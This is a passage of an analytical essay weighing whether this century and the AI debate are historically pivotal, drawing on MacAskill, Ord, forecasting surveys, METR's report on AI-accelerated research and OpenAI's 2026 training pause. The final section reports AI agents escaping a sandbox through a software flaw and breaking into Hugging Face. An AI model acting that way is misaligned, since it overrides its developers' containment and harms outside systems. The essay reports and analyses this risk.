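MacAskill adds that anyone who concludes that they live at the hinge of history should be suspicious of their own reasoning. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, yet people rightly believe the order they see. But if the cards come out in perfect order from two to ace, suit by suit, probably nobody shuffled them. Likewise, someone who believes they live at the hinge is more likely to have made a mistake than to be right. This is a good reason for caution, though its force also depends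 on the prior. In the last column of the table, the same evidence leaves the hypothesis either almost certainly false or probably true.

### Why the earliest centuries might count for more

In the discussion of the 2019 post, Ord objected that a prior giving every century the same probability is wrong here. Extinction or lock-in in one century rules out the same event in a later one, so the probability should fall as one looks further into the future.

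He used Laplace's rule of succession as an illustration. Suppose a decisive event has the same unknown chance of happening in every period, and every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After n periods without the event, the probability of it happening in the next one is 1/(n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives a probability of about 1 in 2,000 for the coming century.

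Ord then argued that one should measure history in people rather than years. About one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century is nearer to 1/20 of human history than 1/2,000. That raises the prior probability that this century is the most influential to about 5%, or 2.5% under the slightly different starting assumption he prefers. Even fairly weak evidence could then raise the probability above 10%.

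MacAskill replied that Laplace's rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. The first person ever to live would have to assign a probability of one half to being the strongest person ever, even if billions more were certain to follow. If there were going to be exactly three people, the rule would give only a three-quarters chance that any of them was the strongest. The answer also depends on the starting point, and counting from the first mammals gives a lower probability than counting from the first cities. He also thinks Ord was assigning a prior to whether a decisive event happens this century, while he was assigning one to whether people now can do more good than anyone else.

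Ord answered that he would not apply the rule to strength when the total population is known, but would use it where the length of the future is unknown or where one event prevents later ones. He also objected that the uniform prior left almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century, whatever the evidence. Both replies seem right, and they make one in a million hard to defend. But they support a declining prior in general more than they support the specific figure of 5%.

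Ord conceded a further weakness in his figure. A rule that makes a decisive event likely this century also makes it likely that one would have happened already. With time counted in centuries, the rule gave humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting this far without one.

Ord had suggested that someone unsure which prior to use could mix them. Equal weights on 5% and one in a million give a prior of about 2.5%, which a likelihood ratio of 4 raises to about 10%. MacAskill objected that the uneventful past should first reduce confidence in models that predict early events. If history so far amounts to 20 periods on the population clock, Ord's model, Laplace's rule, gave a 1 in 21 chance that nothing decisive would happen in any of them, while MacAskill's uniform prior made this almost certain. Equal weights therefore become about 4.5% for Ord's model and 95.5% for MacAskill's. This lowers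 the mixed prior to about 0.2%, and reaching 10% then takes a likelihood ratio of about 54. A ratio of 10 gives only about 2%, while MacAskill's ratio of 100 gives about 17%, which still doesn't justify confidence in the hypothesis but is far too high to dismiss.

### Is it more surprising to be early or to be influential?

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued against MacAskill in 2020 that most of the improbability of living in the most influential century comes from living so early in history. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the first 100 billion is about one in ten trillion. Yet people alive today do seem to be among them. If about a tenth of those 100 billion are alive now, living in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as living this early. Someone who already accepts that we live this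 early therefore has little reason to reject the further factor of ten.

Early times are also plausibly more dangerous. A single disaster could have killed everyone when humanity was a small population in one region, and one might still do so while everyone lives on one planet. No single disaster could reach all of humanity once its colonies are too far apart ever to have contact again. Shlegeris concluded that the sampling argument mainly gives people reason to doubt that they are early. If they are not early, either humanity has no long future or they live in a computer simulation that later people are running.

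He also noticed that the original argument required an extremely safe world. For a civilisation with a constant risk of extinction to have a 0.01% chance of lasting 10 billion centuries, that risk must be about one in a billion per century. MacAskill has since restated the prior to avoid this implication. The prior is now 1/n if civilisation lasts n centuries, and one must separately estimate how long it will last.

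Shlegeris's argument also creates a problem for the case for saving. If invested money keeps growing, those who invest earliest can do far more good than nearly everyone who comes later. That makes people alive now extraordinarily important, which the sampling argument was meant to make improbable. MacAskill's definition excludes good done through investment, so he does not contradict himself, but our being in such an important position is just as large a coincidence. He accepted that living so early justifies raising the hypothesis's probability far above the prior, though he did not think this made it likely.

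Mogensen sees a different problem with MacAskill's version of the hypothesis, which says that people now are among the most influential out of an astronomical number who *will* live. Anyone who knew this would know that humanity would survive, so they would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, that survival is unusually uncertain now. Mogensen suggests saying instead that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which is compatible with a serious risk of extinction.

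This changes the prior a great deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that a million remain. The expected number is about 900,000, and it is tempting to set the prior at 1/900,000. But the correct method is to work out the prior in each case and then average. If this century is the last, it is certain to be the most influential of those remaining. If a million remain, the prior is one in a million. The average is

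0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 0.1

or about 10%. In mathematical terms, the prior is the expected value of 1/N, not 1 divided by the expected value of N.

Mogensen's calculation is correct, and it undermines any argument that infers a tiny prior directly from a huge expected future. However, almost all of the 10% comes from the case in which humanity dies out and there are no later centuries to compare with this one. The calculation therefore shows that this century may well be the most influential one left, but not that people in it can do much to prevent the extinction. A participant in the 2019 discussion made a similar objection to Ord, whose prior also gives a lot of probability to short futures. If one assumes a long future, the chance of being unusually influential is tiny again.

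### Has influence been growing?

MacAskill's other argument, which does not depend on a prior, is that influence has increased over time, mainly because people know more, and will probably keep increasing. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice formed spontaneously in piles of straw. That person could not have protected the world from an asteroid or guessed how long humanity might last, and probably regarded torture and slavery as normal. Most altruists today would rather that person had saved money for them than spent it. By the same reasoning, people in 2400 may wish that today's altruists had saved.

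The comparison with 1600 is convincing, but the recent part of the trend is less clear. MacAskill says people could do little about risks from AI or engineered diseases decades ago. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had discussed the question with him beforehand, replied that Alan Turing and other founders of computing had already written about machines overtaking people, and that scientists feared germ warfare early in the twentieth century. An organised group of altruists could have started work on both. Shulman also pointed out that the first people to work on a problem can often achieve much more than those who join a crowded field, so the best opportunities may disappear even as knowledge grows.

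Mogensen objects that the argument depends on an unclear distinction between spending and investing. MacAskill treats recruiting altruists as investment but seems to treat shaping a religion's values as spending, although both work by influencing people who live later. If any use of money for the sake of the distant future counts as investment, the distinction disappears.

Even with a clear line, a rising trend might not favour saving. Suppose a unit of resources could do 1 unit of good in 1600, whether spent or invested, and can do 100 units today either way. Spending does a hundred times as much good as it did then, but altruists still have no reason to prefer saving. They need to compare spending with investing at each date, whereas MacAskill's historical examples mostly compare spending at different dates.

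### An unusual time, but perhaps not the peak

MacAskill nonetheless thinks the present is very unusual. Because everyone still lives on one planet, a person can communicate with almost anyone else in moments, whereas a message to the nearest star would take four years. The world's population and wealth are also tiny compared with those of a civilisation that fills the galaxy, so a given sum of money is a much larger share of total wealth now than it would be then.

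He considers fast growth the best evidence for the hypothesis. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to produce 10¹⁹ times as much as the whole economy does today, so growth has to slow long before then. People are more likely to come across dangerous or decisive inventions while technology is advancing quickly, so if such inventions determine how the future goes, a period of fast growth is more likely to be influential.

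If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in this period of growth, and the period lasts 10,000 years, an even split gives each of its hundred centuries a 0.1% chance. In 2019 MacAskill put his own probability for this century at between 0.1% and 1%, though he called the range "very made-up and very unstable". In the 2022 chapter he concluded that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years but have probably not been born yet.

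In papers from 2022 onwards, the philosopher David Thorstad developed a separate objection to the time of perils view. He asks how much good it does to prevent extinction in one century if the later ones are just as dangerous. If the risk is a constant 20% per century and each century survived counts as one unit of value, the expected value of the future is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which adds up to 4. Removing this century's risk entirely raises the total to 5. The gain is one century's value at any constant level of risk, because a higher risk makes extinction this century more likely but also shortens the expected future that extinction would cut off.

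The result changes if the risk falls later. The figures below use the same assumptions.

| What happens to the 20% risk | Gain from removing it this century |
|---|---|
| It never falls | 1 century |
| It falls to 1% next century | 20 centuries |
| It falls to 0.1% next century | 200 centuries |
| It falls to 0.1% after ten dangerous centuries | 28 centuries |
| It falls to 0.1% after twenty dangerous centuries | 4 centuries |

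Protecting this century has astronomical value only if the risk soon falls very far. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. Settling other planets would protect people against an asteroid, but MacAskill puts that risk at only about one in a hundred million a year. He agrees that other planets offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence, which could follow people there. Safe superintelligent systems might keep every risk close to zero, but that would be a kind of lock-in. In that case, the time of perils view needs the lock-in view to be at least partly right, so the two don't independently support the claim that the present is the most influential time in history.

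### MacAskill's change of mind

MacAskill has since moved towards the view he criticised. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he now takes seriously the possibility that human-level AI will arrive within three to five years, and works on how to prepare for it. He described his earlier scepticism as reasoning from an outside view, which means assuming that the present is an ordinary time and that long-run trends will continue. Reasoning from an inside view means trying to understand the mechanism that produces the trends. In early 2020, for example, anyone who took the exponential spread of the coronavirus seriously could see that ordinary life was about to change.

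He said he had informally compared the two methods for several years, and that certain people who reasoned from the inside had made better predictions about the pandemic, vaccines, solar power and AI. He wished he had kept a formal record. Without one, it is hard to know whether he remembered their successes better than their failures. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, do not share many of his new views.

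His more specific argument is that spending on AI can rise from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once, and that it has been doing so. He therefore expects unusually fast progress over five to ten years, which he called "a special time". This partly answers his own earlier objection, because it gives a reason to single out these years from several centuries of growth. But other periods, including later ones, could still be more influential.

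MacAskill has also become less willing to leave problems to successors. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that people cannot always delegate the problems of rapid technological change to future AI systems, even very capable ones, because some decisions may come before those systems are ready or trusted. He still thinks people know too little about what a good future would be. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he warned against locking in today's best guesses, because nobody can yet see the errors in them.

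The choice between spending and saving also arises over shorter periods. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from the organisation where MacAskill now works, considers how to spend resources when nobody knows how soon human-level AI will arrive. It separates the probability of each arrival date from how much good the resources would do if that date were right. An early date may leave fewer people time to help, but it also leaves less time to learn what helps, so urgency alone does not settle when to spend.

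### An influential time and an important debate

The dispute is less of an obstacle to claims about the AI debate than it first appears, because most of MacAskill's million centuries lie in the future and Lanos ranks the AI debate only against past debates. Even MacAskill's earlier position favours the present over the past, since his argument that influence has kept growing implies that people now have more of it than anyone before them.

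But MacAskill measures a time's influence by how much good one more unit of resources could do, whereas a debate's importance depends on the total change it makes. When a debate grows from ten participants to ten million, its total effect may increase even as the effect of each extra person shrinks. MacAskill attended the seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and found them frustrating because he thought they would have little impact. He now says the book has been enormously influential. If so, the few people at those seminars may each have had more influence over AI than almost anyone who joined the debate later.

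Under MacAskill's definition, this century could be the most influential in history because it offers the best opportunities, even if everyone ignored them. If everyone did ignore them, the AI debate would have almost no effect.

Lock-in seems to avoid this problem, because an outcome that lasts a billion years makes even a tiny change in its probability valuable. But it would also make earlier debates more important. A machine that preserved human values forever would preserve values that people had already argued over for centuries. If those values ruled out slavery, some of the credit for a billion years of freedom would belong to the campaigners of 1787. The AI debate would be the most important only if it did more than the earlier debates to determine which values lasted.

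## Artificial intelligence: what forecasts and measurements show so far

Researchers have asked a large panel to rank AI against earlier technologies, though nobody can measure whether it will lock in people's values for a billion years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, began surveying 339 experts in June 2025, including leading computer scientists, prominent economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. It put the same questions to superforecasters and members of the American public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results.

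### From windshield wipers to the rise of humans

In the first survey, each person gave the probability of AI "achieving the following levels of net impact on human society" by the end of 2040. The levels come from a scale that the statistician and writer Nate Silver modelled on the Richter scale for earthquakes. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026. The table shows the average answers from this second round, taken from the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The last row is 100% minus the other three.

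| Level | Examples in the question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: alters the fate of the planet | the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 8: technology of the century | electricity, automobiles | 35% | 34% |
| 5 to 7: technology of the month, year or decade | windshield wipers, video recorders, credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |

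Experts most often placed AI at the same level as electricity. They gave a 35% chance that AI will reach Level 9 or above. In 2025, they gave 32% and the public gave 22%. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Most individual forecasts changed little. Of the experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

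Level 9 would put AI on a par with farming and the Industrial Revolution, and only Level 10 is clearly above every earlier technology. Experts give Level 10 about one chance in nine, but they were asked about AI's impact by 2040, only 18 years after the release of ChatGPT. A panel that judged the steam engine that early would have ranked it far too low, so someone who expects AI to surpass everything else by 2100 could still give Level 10 a small probability.

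The scale is roughly logarithmic, which makes the averages misleading. If each level means ten times the impact of the one below, Level 10 accounts for about 80% of AI's expected impact, even though experts give it only an 11% chance, and Level 8 accounts for less than 3%. Ranking AI by expected value therefore relies mostly on the least likely of the high outcomes, which also has the least evidence behind it.

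The names of the levels suggest a base rate. If a technology of the millennium comes along once in a thousand years, the chance of one in any given 15 years is about 1.5%. Raising that to 35% requires evidence about AI with a likelihood ratio of about 35, a little less than that of the diplomats' markings in the cable study. A ratio that high isn't absurd, but part of it only reflects that the panel was considering the most prominent technology of its time and not one picked at random.

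### Probabilities that nobody can score

Murphy and colleagues told the panel that the ranking question "will not be resolved as it is inherently subjective". The Institute paid experts about $167 per survey and gave ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful explanations on this question, so panellists could earn more for a good argument but not for a correct answer. The answers are opinions expressed as probabilities, but they still have some value.

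Another question in the same survey has the opposite problem. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match in 2030. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A panellist who sees a 51% chance that everyone will vote for "rapid" and a 49% chance that no one will could reasonably answer 51% or 100%, depending on how the Institute scores the answer. At least one participant admitted misreading the question. The Institute corrected the wording of its main results, but nobody can now establish how the panellists interpreted the question.

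The ranking question avoids this mistake because respondents give a probability directly, but no later event can show who was right. The best available check is how the same people do on questions that can be settled, and so far their forecasts of AI's performance on tests look too cautious. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 75% of the problems in the main tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the harder fourth tier, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared that tier saturated. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person about 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting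 Research Institute.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts that experts and superforecasters made in 2022 on 38 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By mid-2025 the two groups had done about equally well, so neither is obviously the better one to ask. Both were too cautious about AI systems' test scores. That is a reason to raise their estimates of AI's importance, but only somewhat, since a system can pass a test long before it changes how people live.

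### What AI has changed so far

ChatGPT brought AI to a mass audience in late 2022, about four years ago. Americans adopted it quickly. The economist Alexander Bick and his colleagues estimated that about 39% of working-age adults used generative AI, which produces text and images, by August 2024. Personal computers had reached about 20% three years after IBM's first model went on sale. But AI was easier to adopt, because anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free, whereas a family in 1984 had to buy a computer.

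Most of this use was light. Murphy and colleagues estimated that AI assisted about 4% of American working hours in November 2024. Even if people had produced twice as much in those hours, total output would have risen by only about 4%. The share has presumably grown since, and some users report large time savings. In *The AI expectations gap*, a survey of US adults for Anthropic by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), 26% of those who use AI at work said that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less. But these are people's own estimates for tasks that suit AI well, and such tasks make up only part of anyone's working day.

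The effects on employment are also small overall, but serious for one group of young workers. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen that found a sharp fall in entry-level hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, the three economists found no widespread displacement, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The threshing machines displaced a larger share of rural workers, and few people now rank them among history's great inventions.

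National accounts show spending on AI more clearly than the effects of using it. The economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025 to the categories that include AI investment, mainly computing equipment and software. Building a data centre raises demand whether or not its customers earn more from using it. Investment figures are good evidence of what investors expect, but they don't show that AI has made the businesses using it more profitable.

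Earlier technologies also had small economic effects at first. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not speed up until 1995. AI's small economic effects after four years are therefore very weak evidence that it will not rival electricity, but much stronger evidence against forecasts that it would transform the economy within a few years.

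### What economists expect by 2030

Economists don't expect anything like a new Industrial Revolution in the next few years. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports on a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and his colleagues. On average, the economists put the probability of moderate AI progress by 2030 at 47% and of rapid progress at 14%. If progress is rapid, they expect the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall from 61.9% to 59.3%.

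Two accounts of the survey differ in emphasis. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, highlights the fastest scenarios, in which growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, stresses that moderate progress would add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, making the economy at most about 1% larger after five years. He writes that even with rapid progress, only AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year.

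These forecasts seem hard to reconcile with a 35% chance that AI will rank with agriculture or above. They come from different people and end ten years earlier, which may explain part of the gap. Growth of 4% a year is also high by historical standards, since British output per head grew by only about half a percent a year in the early nineteenth century. If AI kept growth at 4% for a century, it could well rank with industrialisation, but five years of fast growth would be an ordinary boom.

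Other forecasts come closer to the measures on which industrialisation stands out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that rapid progress could raise life expectancy by ten years and prevent over a million deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate. Life expectancy rose by about 36 years between 1800 and 2000, so a gain of ten would be more than a quarter as large. But these gains depend on rapid progress, and the disagreement over whether that will happen is now mainly about whether AI can speed up its own development.

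### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies employ researchers to write code, run experiments and design new models. If AI systems do more of this work, better systems should arrive sooner and could then speed up the work again. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement, and they call the runaway version an intelligence explosion.

When AI speeds up AI research, progress keeps accelerating only if the help from AI grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Suppose that each new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop. A one-time doubling of research speed cuts that to six months, so ten generations take five years instead of ten. If every generation makes research on the next one twice as fast, the intervals are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, and any number of generations would fit within two years. But if each generation is also twice as hard to develop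 as the last, the two effects cancel and every generation takes 12 months. A measurement of today's research speed alone can't show whether the help is growing faster than the difficulty.

The most direct measurement comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published their report on 5 November 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes their conclusion that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months, on an index that combines many test scores. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

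Anthropic's own figures for its speed-up had been rising. In September it had still found no sustained doubling of its pace, but its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more. Many outsiders had expected less. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up either.

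METR's estimates range from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so progress that would once have taken ten years might take anywhere from just over three years to nearly eight. The comparison covers only about a year of faster progress. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, the most important finding for whether a runaway could occur. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with much of the other important evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that publishing the data could have helped competitors. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

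Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the tests overstate AI's abilities. Tests that are scored automatically need tasks with a clear right answer, and most real work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts based on such tests with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the tasks AI completes reliably in real research are far shorter than forecast. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the best-known forecasts implied.

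METR and Naam studied different companies, and both could be right. A model's test scores can improve twice as fast while its usefulness on messy work grows slowly. If that is happening, the feedback will be weak, because AI research is itself messy work. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, which suggests that AI is already helping considerably at Anthropic, but outsiders can't check the part of the report that would settle the question.

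Forecasters have reacted strongly anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027. Mowshowitz, who is also very worried, puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he warns that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility.

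### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that faster AI research does not necessarily change the world quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish three stages: inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products and reorganising work around them. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because the later stages depend on how fast people and institutions can change. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, and better generators would not have shortened that time much.

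They add that the delays are longest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the health software company Epic meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time the warning was of little use. Driverless cars also had a slow start. Google began work on them in 2009, and Murphy and colleagues estimate that they provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert expects 20% by 2030, so rapid growth can follow even a long delay.

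Unlike electricity, AI might remove some of the delays itself. A capable system might plan the reorganisation, or let a new company with hardly any staff undercut the old ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of the knowledge this work requires comes only from practice in the real world, where experiments take time and cost money. Their argument is convincing for hospitals and power grids but weaker for software, where a company can test a change within minutes and undo it if it fails.

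Slow adoption also limits AI's benefits more than it limits the risk of catastrophe. A cure does little good until doctors use it, but one group with a new weapon could do enormous harm even if few others had adopted AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people will misuse AI, and they think the best response is to strengthen defences against the later stages of an attack, such as screening for dangerous biological materials. They doubt that a system could seize control by itself, because they distinguish between how capable a system is and how much power people give it.

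Their view corresponds to Level 8 on the Institute's scale, the experts' most common answer. If they are right, AI will probably still be one of the most important technologies of the century, though not the most important in history. Narayanan, a leading sceptic, also co-wrote the panel report, which makes it harder to dismiss the panel as a creation of people who expect superintelligence.

### Which effects would last

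The figures so far concern significance, but claims that AI matters more than everything before it usually depend on persistence as well. Two of the effects people predict would last far longer than a boom or a recession. Human extinction would be permanent, and a small group might use AI to gain power that nobody could take back.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of related but milder events. The table shows the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of all people die within five years.

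| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are alarming, but they give little evidence about whether the effects would last. The Black Death was about that deadly and left no lasting bend in Muehlhauser's charts. A catastrophe of that size could be the worst event in history and still leave the long-run future much as it would have been. The figures also don't show how much of the difference faster AI would cause, since a world with faster AI progress may also differ in other ways, such as how fiercely governments compete.

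Forecasts of extinction depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. In 2023 the same Institute published an experiment in which members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of rare events such as a lightning strike. Experts' estimates probably vary less with the question's format, but experts have no record of past human extinctions to work from either. The evidence consists of arguments about what a very capable system would do and experiments on much weaker ones. Someone who finds the arguments persuasive can reasonably give extinction a probability of several percent. It is hard to see what would show that the right figure is 5% and not 0.5%, and that tenfold difference directly affects the ranking.

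The claim that AI could lead to permanent rule by a few people has a somewhat better historical basis. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. In August 1991, for instance, Soviet units did not storm the Russian parliament for the coup's leaders, and the coup collapsed within days. If machines could do the work of soldiers and police, that check might disappear. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight large democracies among the world's biggest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. But countries have often recovered from authoritarian rule, as Spain and South Korea did. The forecast covers only the loss of democracy, and the claim that AI would make that loss permanent still rests on argument.

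The contingency of AI itself looks low. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese companies build broadly similar systems, and if one of them had never existed, the others would probably have reached the same point within a year or two. AI resembles movable type in this respect, since several people were close to inventing it. Who controls the systems and how carefully companies release them are probably more contingent. Even a short delay or a single rule could matter enormously if such choices determine whether a permanent catastrophe happens. If they affect only the next few years of profits and jobs, they will matter about as much as similar choices about electricity did.

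### What the agreement of rivals is worth

With so few measurements, many people rely on what insiders say. Company heads who want to build AI and critics who want to stop them often agree that nothing else is as important. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is, because both sides benefit when people believe the claim. A company head can use it to attract investors, recruits and government contracts, and a campaigner needs it to persuade people that the danger is urgent.

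A motive to exaggerate makes a person's statement weaker evidence for a claim, but it doesn't refute the claim. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of being the most important technology in history, and an expert with nothing to gain would say that it is 90% of the time if this were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The expert is nine times as likely to say so if it is true, so the statement raises the probability to 50%. A company head who would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false is only 1.5 times as likely to say so if it is true, so the same statement raises the probability to about 14%. It would be evidence against the claim only if the company head were more likely to say it when the claim was false, and having a product to sell doesn't have that effect.

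The people making these claims are also less independent than one would expect from their number. Mother Jones points out that the people who most fear extreme risks from AI form a small community. Ajeya Cotra, one of the most prominent, works at METR and is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. When many of them shortened their forecasts in November 2026, they were largely reacting to the same METR report, so these changes should count as little more than one new piece of evidence. METR could study Anthropic only because the company gave it access. Anton Korinek, who helped organise the economists' letter on AI, is also an author of Anthropic's survey.

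That survey suggests that Anthropic's employees believe what their leaders say in public. Sacher and colleagues found that 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. They could sincerely believe this and still be wrong, because people who expect a great deal of AI are more likely to join an AI company. They may also know more than the public, since they use the newest systems every day. The survey can't separate these explanations, and the company that published it has an interest in the answer.

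If incentives or selection explained everything, people in the industry should stand out in other surveys too. They do in Karger's, where Klement suspects some of them of "talking your own book", or promoting their own investments. In the Institute's panel, however, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between industry professionals, economists, computer scientists and policy researchers, perhaps because most of the industry members don't work for the leading AI companies. The industry members' forecasts were also far below those of the companies' heads, so the most extreme claims come from a much narrower group than the industry as a whole.

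Past predictions are a more direct test of whether company heads exaggerate. In AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), only one of five settled predictions came true. Elon Musk was wrong that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei was too early in expecting AI to write 90% of code that year. But the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its sample isn't representative. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Company heads were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months took between six and 18. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and he chose which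 forecasts to compare, so he isn't neutral either.

If Todd is roughly right, company heads deserve more trust about what AI will soon be able to do than their incentives alone would suggest. That trust does not extend very far to claims about AI's place in history, because nobody can hold a company head to a ranking that historians will settle in 2100. A prediction that AI will write most of a company's code, by contrast, can be checked within a year or two and may embarrass the person who made it. The superforecasters' change of mind may be better evidence of AI's historical importance. They have no product to sell, they had been among the most sceptical, and between 2025 and 2026 they raised their estimate of AI's place in history by about twice as much as the experts did.

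## The debate over artificial intelligence: what it has changed so far

How the AI debate ranks in importance also depends on its leverage, meaning how much it changes the probability of an outcome. The debate has had some leverage if it has changed what companies build, when they build it, or the rules they follow. In 2026, companies and governments made several decisions that slowed or constrained AI development, and there are dated public records of most of them.

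Sanders and campaigners such as Yudkowsky want to halt work on more powerful systems. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and many of their employees, say they want to continue more slowly and with more outside checks. The Trump administration wants as few limits as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict research. A large and varied group worries less about superintelligence than about jobs, children's use of chatbots, or data centres' electricity use.

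### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It ran them without their usual safety restrictions in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents used a software flaw to escape the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

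On 10 August, Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to pause AI development. Eight days later, OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Axios reported that the pause was two weeks long. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* doesn't mention the letter. It cites the model's break-in and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. A company has little reason to admit that a senator influenced it, so the omission doesn't show that the letter had no effect. Still, the break-in alone would have been reason enough to stop and make repairs.

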